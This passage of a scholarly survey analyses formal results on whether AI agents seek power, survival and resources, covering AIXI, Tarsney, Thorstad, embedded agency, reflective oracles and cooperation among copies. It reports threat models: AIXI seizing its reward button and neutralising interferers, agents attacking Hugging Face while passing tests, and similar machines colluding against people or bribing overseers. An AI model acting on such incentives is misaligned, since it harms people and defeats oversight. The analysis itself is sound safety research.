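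The theorems still hold inside some environments in the universal class, because it contains computable environments that consist of regions and resources. The agent must know the environment and have the right kind of goal. AIXI is close to indifferent to everything except the process that produces its reward. By the definition of an optimal policy, it takes resources if some plan to take them has a higher expected reward under $\xi$ than every plan that leaves them alone. This holds without a list of regions.

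The hard part is showing that such a plan exists and that AIXI recognises it. The agent in the earlier keyboard example never typed the four keys that would have started a useful machine, because it thought they would probably do nothing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoid this problem by assuming an agent that is more or less omniscient. They also acknowledge that their agent is outside the universe it acts on, which makes its survival awkward to represent.

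Their theorems are simple, as they say themselves, but the theorems identify what someone would have to show to predict restraint, which is either that the region's resources are not worth the effort of taking them or that the agent's goal gives enough weight to leaving the region as it is. An agent that learns might also show restraint because it does not know what the resources could do.

### Power as a range of lotteries

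In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that the earlier theorems assume too much about agents' goals and surroundings. He replaces states and regions with a decision tree of choices, chance events and a finite set of final outcomes. Each plan leads to a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

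His agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is random in a weak sense. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes does not change how likely the function is, no type of function is impossible, and the agent almost certainly has some preference. Under these conditions, he proves several results about a choice between two positions:

- If one position offers every lottery that the other does and at least one more, the agent is more likely to choose it.
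- If the wider range extends beyond the narrower one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. It will also accept some risk of a bad outcome to get there, provided the risk is small enough.
- If the wider range contains only a relabelled copy of the narrower one, the agent is at least as likely to choose it as the other.

Tarsney argues that this supports the claim that survival is useful for most goals. With some idealisation, a living agent can do nothing and get whatever would happen after its death, so staying alive offers every lottery that death does and usually more. That idealisation fails when the outcomes are histories, because a history in which the agent lives and does nothing is different from one in which it dies, even if the rest of the world ends up the same. Only the result about relabelled copies remains, so the agent is at least as likely to choose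 the wider range, but possibly no more likely.

The illustration with three moves shows the same dependence on outcomes. The percept that follows stopping never follows inventing, so inventing does not offer every outcome that stopping does. But the four percept histories that can follow inventing include a relabelled copy of the single one that follows stopping. When histories also include actions, each move leads to four histories, and any move's histories can be relabelled as any other's.

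### Choices that power cannot rank

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can correctly predict the more likely choice in every case. In his counterexample, the agent can either rule out one outcome or make one more likely. With ten outcomes, ruling one out leaves each of the other nine with a probability of 1/9. Favouring one gives it a probability of 1/4 and each of the others 1/12.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
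|---|---|---|
| Finds nine outcomes good (1) and one bad (0) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Finds one outcome good (1) and nine bad (0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An easily pleased agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Which power a random agent prefers therefore depends on which kind is more common, and assuming random goals does not determine that. An actual reward seeker could be either kind. One that already earns almost the maximum reward resembles the easily pleased agent, and Cohen's agent with its camera covered wants power mainly for protection.

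The theorem is less of an obstacle when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney points out that every expected-utility maximiser with a preference would find such power attractive unless it already expects a very good result or the downsides of trying are too great. He thinks instrumental convergence may predict much less in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things the agent might want.

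He adds that absolute power may be impossible if outcomes are described in enough detail. This is certainly true when the outcomes are histories, because after its first action an agent can no longer bring about any history that begins with a different action. For example, an inventor that becomes enormously powerful can never produce the history in which it lived quietly from the start. This loss matters only if the agent's goal depends on that difference.

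### Whether random goals predict real behaviour

Even a correct theorem about random goals may not predict what actual machines will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would help many agents from the claim that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

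This is a good objection to arguments that move directly from usefulness to behaviour. It is less reassuring about AIXI, which has no separate concern for fairness that could outweigh a gain in reward. AIXI would refrain from the robbery only if it expected robbery to bring less reward. Whether an agent with several values would refrain depends on how strong its other values are. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem makes the same comparison in terms of utility.

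Thorstad also argues that counting options is too easy to manipulate. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could then solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland. Anyone who replies that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same must accept that how the agent values states matters as well as how many there are.

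The objection also applies directly to percept histories. Suppose that after stopping, the keys let the agent choose one of 100 pictures of sheep. The probability that the best outcome is one that follows stopping is then 100/106, or about 94%. If the goal treats all the pictures alike, the probability returns to 1/7. A defender of the theorems could reply by counting only the differences that the agent's training would lead it to care about. This repair is reasonable, but it requires knowledge about training that the theorems were not supposed to require.

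His third objection is that we learn little about how an agent will behave by redistributing its rewards. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but this does not make it likely that the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes increases the number of swaps that produce a criminal without making the person any more dangerous. Thorstad argues that a capable machine with reasonably good training could likewise reliably acquire decent values, however many bad ones are conceivable.

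The theorems are best defended as describing a default for when nobody knows what training will produce. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, but add that it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli's result supports this defence because it concerns the training process. It applies when changing the reward can change what the trained agent pursues, which is also what makes a training method useful. But it counts possible rewards equally, whereas designers choose very few of them.

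Thorstad sees language models as evidence that training can produce decent values. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows the model could recognise the problem when someone described it, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent will do during a long task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while trying to pass tests.

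Thorstad also reports the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Whether it does depends on what those people would have made possible. Suppose an agent working alone could invent four devices, while a society left free could invent 1,000 that the agent could then buy. If the agent wanted as many options as possible, it would leave the society alone, unless it could take over and still get the devices. AIXI would leave the society alone only if it expected the society's inventions to increase its reward by more than control would.

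Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real machines are random either. He says those goals might predictably lead to restraint, or match human values well enough that any power the machines acquire would be harmless. But he notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. That chance depends on how people choose and train the agent's goals, and his theorems assume almost nothing about this process.

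## What changes when the agent is part of the world it models

AIXI and most of the other agents discussed so far choose their actions from outside the world where they might gather resources. A real machine is part of that world, so anything that can move a robot's arm can also move its processor.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and has a mind large enough to hold every game he might be playing. Nothing in the game can touch his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and can change herself. No fixed boundary separates her from her surroundings. AIXI is a good theoretical model of Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant want an equally clear theory of Emmy.

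### What AIXI cannot represent about itself

The objection is that AIXI would model its own position in the world incorrectly even on an unlimited computer. Its choice rule takes a maximum at every later step, so it plans as if it will always remember the past perfectly and choose the best available action. The programs it considers only supply percepts, so none of them can change how AIXI takes the maximum.

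AIXI is also missing from its own class, since no program can compute its policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that the usual convergence guarantee therefore fails if the true environment contains other AIXI agents.

AIXI*tl*, a computable version of AIXI, has the same problem. It considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps, but *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue on LessWrong, notes that the agent itself is roughly of size $t \cdot 2^l$. With $l = 1{,}000$, the agent does about $10^{301}$ times as much work as any program it considers, so none of them can simulate it.

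### Damage that a designer has to add

Suppose a robot has ten steps left and four levers. It knows that one lever gives a reward of 1 unit per pull and the others give nothing. Before it starts, it can collect a bonus of 2 units by walking through a magnetic field, but the field would scramble its processor and leave it pulling levers at random.

| Plan | Value if the robot assumes it will keep choosing well | Actual expected reward |
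|---|---|---|
| Avoid the field | 10 | 10 |
| Walk through the field | 12 | 4.5 |

AIXI can still choose correctly if it finds a suitable environment in the universal class. The class contains a world in which the field makes the robot's arm go to a random lever, whatever command it receives. Under that hypothesis, walking through the field is worth 4.5. AIXI would wrongly believe that its mind was intact and its arm was faulty, but it would avoid the field. It can handle any other damage in the same way, provided the damage amounts to a computable change in its actions or percepts.

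A commenter on the dialogue says Hutter holds a similar view, that AIXI would learn about its body by watching itself through a camera, much as a person sees their own hand while writing. The commenter adds that this might not cover the part of AIXI that produces and stores its actions.

AIXI may not find the right environment in time. A person who sees others suffer brain damage concludes that their own thinking is vulnerable too. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that AIXI can't draw this conclusion because it does not regard itself as one of the minds it observes. The dialogue also finds fault with three ways in which designers might supply the missing knowledge:

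- **Penalties.** The programmers lower the reward as the robot approaches a cliff. AIXI may notice that the penalties depend on somebody watching and test the edge when nobody is there.
- **Inner sensors.** A scanner reports the state of each transistor. AIXI learns to predict the reports, but it still plans as if nothing could corrupt its memory.
- **A symbol for death.** A program that prints the past percepts and then "death" forever is longer than some program that continues the old pattern. AIXI therefore gives it little weight until it has seen the symbol.

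Commenters answer that children also need protection until they learn what is dangerous, and that people were intelligent before neuroscience existed. These are good replies for dangers like cliffs and anvils, since supervision can teach an agent to avoid them even if it lacks a correct theory of its own mind.

They work less well for partial damage. Suppose the field leaves AIXI weighing every program in the class but planning only one step ahead. To predict its later actions, an environment would have to compute what such a planner does, and no program can do this exactly. For AIXI to take this damage fully into account, a designer would have to write it into the model by hand. Treating missing probability as death is one such addition, but it covers only the case where the agent stops altogether.

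### Why AIXI would not pay for a faster processor

Suppose a safe contains 100 units of reward and opens with a three-digit code. The agent has one attempt, so a blind guess is worth 0.1 units. If the code is written on paper in a locked room, any agent would trade up to 99.9 units for the key.

Now suppose the code is the last three digits of an enormous calculation whose rules the agent knows. A real machine that could not finish the calculation would trade up to 99.9 units for a computer that could. AIXI would trade nothing, because it has unlimited computing power and already knows the answer.

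AIXI could still acquire computers for other purposes, such as renting them out or having them control 1,000 robots while it sends one short command per step. But it would gain nothing from a faster version of the processor it runs on, since it already assumes that all its later choices will be the best possible.

A real machine built on the same design would not learn from experience that extra processors help it. Suppose somebody adds processors and its reward rises from 0.6 to 0.8 per step. Its model predicts percepts from actions, so it attributes the rise to the better actions it took after the upgrade. Its planner assumes that it could have taken those actions without the upgrade, so it calculates no benefit from buying more processors.

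Results about AIXI can therefore show a motive to acquire things that affect percepts, such as cameras, money and energy, but not a motive to acquire things that improve thinking. Better thinking may be one of the main reasons a real machine would want resources. Consistent with this, the dialogue predicts that AIXI would seize its reward button and neutralise anyone who might interfere, but would improve its own design only in ways its programmers had taught it to value.

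### An agent made of the world's own bits

When Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code in 2011, a computer outside the environment still ran that code. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the outside computer. Their agent is a set of bits in the environment's memory, and the environment carries out all its computation. If $\pi_t$ stands for those bits at step $t$, the best agent is

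$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability of what the world will do to the bits, $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is a discount weight. The only choice in the formula is the initial program $\pi_1$, which the programmers choose. It can be at most $\tilde l$ bits long, because the best program for an unknown world might otherwise be infinite. After that the world runs, and the agent's decisions are part of the world's computation.

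Orseau and Ring give an example in the Game of Life. The utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy it. The best initial program is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. Orseau and Ring suggest this program may have to learn about its surroundings and react intelligently.

Some invented numbers show how the formula could favour collecting material. If gliders destroy an unprotected heart with probability 10% per step, the heart survives nine steps on average. If the program spends five steps building a wall that then cuts the risk to 1% per step, the heart survives about 62 steps on average. But if building the wall attracted gliders and raised the risk during construction above about 40% per step, the program would do better without a wall.

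In this framework, the environment determines how much the agent can compute, so a faster processor can be valuable when it helps the agent finish a task sooner. Orseau and Ring say that their agent can improve the physical device that runs it, whereas AIXI can neither predict nor control such changes.

The framework allows for both kinds of resource, but Orseau and Ring prove nothing about whether an agent would seek either. The answer depends on $\rho$, and they admit that they have little insight into it. They do show that if the environment contains the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run, because for any agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and all others a reward of 1.

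The framework also makes it unclear what acquiring resources means. After the first step, $\pi_t$ can cover the entire world, and a utility function might count live cells wherever they are, so nothing would distinguish the agent from what it has acquired. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) gives the agent a more definite location. It describes an agent as an automaton simulated inside a world that can run any algorithm and in which every finite computation fits into a bounded region. One could then ask whether an agent would enlarge its region, although the definition does not settle this.

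*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls Orseau and Ring's framework elegant but concludes that it is not the basis of a solution for embedded agents. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

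### Trusting a more powerful successor

An agent may value better hardware or software and still be unable to justify installing it. AIXI assumes that its future self will choose well. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study an agent that must justify this assumption. The agent departs from a default action only if it finds a formal proof that the alternative is at least as good.

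Suppose an agent that acts only on what it can prove considers installing a faster version of itself that follows the same rule. To approve the change, it needs to know that whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same proof system, the agent must therefore know that its own system never proves a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove that about itself. The agent therefore cannot approve even an obviously good upgrade in this way. This difficulty is known as the Löbian obstacle.

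Adding the missing trust as an assumption can produce bad decisions. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants somebody to press a button but does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or prove that waiting again is fine. So it waits, every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

One partial solution uses a series of ever weaker proof systems, so an agent that starts at level seven can approve only seven rewrites. A second allows unlimited rewrites, but only for a restricted type of claim, such as that the AI does not destroy the world up to any given time.

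These results suggest that an agent may want to improve its own thinking and still be unable to do so. But they apply only to agents that require proof before they accept an upgrade. A machine that tested upgrades by trial and error, or left the decision to its engineers, would not need a proof. Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that purely logical agents are unrealistic, but they expect similar problems in other designs.

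### Putting the agent into its own class

Adding AIXI to the class of environments it models is difficult because some program could then determine what the agent will do and bring about the opposite. Reflective oracles avoid this contradiction. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle, such as whether a given program prints 1 with probability greater than 1/2.

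A program can ask a reflective oracle whether its own probability of printing 1 is above one half, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would always print 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always print 1. However, the definition of a reflective oracle allows random answers when the probability is exactly one half. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, which is consistent with the definition. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that every reflective oracle has to answer this way for such a program.

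An agent can use the oracle to choose its actions. Suppose one action is worth 0.7 and another 0.5. A program can print 1 with probability 1/2 plus half the difference, which is 0.6. The oracle reports that this is more than 1/2, so the agent takes the first action. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle's random answer breaks the tie. The agent's policy is therefore a program with access to the oracle. If the class consists of all such programs, it includes worlds that contain other agents of the same kind.

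No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that one is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to its answers. The paper also shows that reflective oracles cannot decide which programs eventually stop, because their random answers remove too much information. Wyeth and Hutter value the limit computability result because it gives reflective AIXI, the version of the agent that uses such an oracle, an approximation that improves the longer it runs.

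The change also affects how the agent reasons about its own survival. A reflective AIXI can consider a world in which a magnetic field limits it to planning one step ahead, because a program with the oracle can work out what such a planner does. The oracle also turns the programs' semimeasures into ordinary probability distributions, so there is no missing probability to interpret as death. Negative rewards should then no longer make the agent suicidal as Martin and colleagues described. Both points are inferences from the construction, and neither proves that the agent will protect itself.

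Even after this change, reflective AIXI has no limit on its computation, so more computing power has no value to it. Wyeth and Hutter call this unlimited computation a serious limitation, which leaves it unclear how the agent would treat repeated self-improvement.

### Predicting actions along with percepts

Wyeth and Hutter also analyse a more direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's universal mixture to the entire sequence of actions and percepts, as if the same rules produced both. If $\xi_J$ is this mixture, the agent predicts its next percept by

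$$\xi_J(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \frac{\xi_J(h_{<t}a_te_t)}{\xi_J(h_{<t}a_t)} .$$

The agent's own action now counts as evidence about the world. Suppose it gives equal weight to a world where the reward is always 1 and one where it is always 0. The first world's program predicts with probability 0.9 that the agent will press the left button, and the second with probability 0.1. Joint AIXI expects a reward of 0.9 from pressing left and 0.1 from pressing right, although neither button affects the reward. AIXI would expect 0.5 from each. Choosing an action because it is evidence of a good outcome is called evidential decision theory.

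An agent that predicts its own actions can also be unable to evaluate some of its choices. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take \$5 or \$10 and knows from its own code that it will take the \$5. Taking the \$10 then has probability zero, so the probability of any result given that action is 0/0, which is undefined. Joint AIXI avoids this because its mixture never gives an action a probability of zero.

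Joint AIXI's learning can fail in a very simple environment, where each percept is a copy of the latest action. AIXI's mixture contains this environment, so the probability it gives to a run of correct copies never drops below a fixed positive number. Theorem 7 of Wyeth and Hutter shows that under joint AIXI's mixture, this probability tends to zero for some infinite sequence of actions. For example, if the joint mixture repeatedly gave the correct copy a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole run would fall below 0.00003 after 100 such steps. By Theorem 8, the joint mixture's probabilities do not always stay above any fixed positive fraction of AIXI's, so proofs that rely on such a bound do not carry over.

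The sequence must be one that no program can compute, as if an adversary had chosen it. Rescaling the mixture so that its probabilities add to 1 solves part of the problem. By Theorem 11, if the interaction never ends, the probability that the rescaled mixture gives to the correct next percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment in the class, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

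They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a harmful sequence itself. Its own policy, not an adversary, chooses its actions, and it might learn well from the histories it creates. So neither the failure nor the success establishes how a deployed agent would behave.

None of these theorems concerns survival or resources. Joint AIXI also still appears to make the lever robot's mistake. Its mixture can include a rule that the robot acts at random after passing through the field. But when it plans, it ignores its predictions of its own later actions and assumes it will take the best ones, so it would still value walking through the field at 12.

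An agent that used those predictions could do better. Self-AIXI, for instance, optimises only its next action and predicts its later ones. If its model of itself included the effects of the field, it would value the walk at 4.5 and stay away. A machine with limited computing power could use the same method to estimate how much extra processors are worth, because it could predict that it would choose better after an upgrade. Nobody has proved a general result of this kind, but the example suggests that it would require the agent's plans to depend on how well it expects to think later.

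### Several embedded agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends joint prediction to worlds with several agents. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes both the agent and its surroundings. The paper uses reflective oracles, or an alternative called the reflective universal inductor, to ensure that the agents belong to the universes they consider. The inductor is a universal predictor that programs in its own class can use.

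The paper proves that such agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. It also proves that a preference for simple universes makes agents expect some similarity, because a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs.

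This can affect how agents divide resources. Suppose two machines share a power supply, and each can either share it or grab it. Each gets 3 units if both share and 1 if both grab. If only one grabs, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other machine does, grabbing brings more. But if an evidential reasoner believes with probability $q$ that the other machine will choose as it does, sharing is better when

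$$3q > q + 5(1-q), \qquad \text{that is, when } q > \tfrac{5}{7} .$$

Identical copies would therefore share. This reasoning favours restraint towards similar agents, but it gives people little protection if the machines expect people to choose differently from them. Similar machines could also use it to coordinate against people. An overseer that considered accepting a bribe from a more powerful agent, as in Cohen's argument, could expect overseers of the same design to accept as well. The paper's theorems concern how agents predict and respond to one another and do not show which of these outcomes to expect.

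### What an ideal agent can still show

Defenders of AIXI can reply that an ideal does not have to describe a real machine in order to set limits for it. Because AIXI is optimal under the universal mixture, a machine that now follows policy $\pi$ and would follow $\pi'$ after an upgrade to its processor can gain at most

$$V^{\pi'}_{\xi} - V^{\pi}_{\xi} \;\le\; V^{*}_{\xi} - V^{\pi}_{\xi} .$$

Suppose the ideal policy earns 0.65 per step and a machine has 1,000 steps left. If the machine earns 0.1 per step, better thinking can add up to 550 units to its total. If it already earns 0.6, the most it can gain is 50. The incentive to think better, which AIXI lacks, therefore shrinks as a machine approaches the ideal. For a very capable machine, AIXI's incentives to seek cameras, money and energy may be a reasonable guide to most of the machine's own incentives.

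The limit holds only for the actions and percepts in the model. *The Problem with AIXI* points out that a physical agent also affects its surroundings in ways it did not choose, such as through the heat its circuits give off. An upgrade that let a machine send radio signals through its own wiring would give it new actions, so the inequality would no longer bound the gain from the upgrade.

A limit on reward does not limit behaviour either. In the keyboard example, AIXI never types the four keys because it expects to be worse off if it tries. A less capable machine with the same evidence might overestimate its chances and type them anyway.
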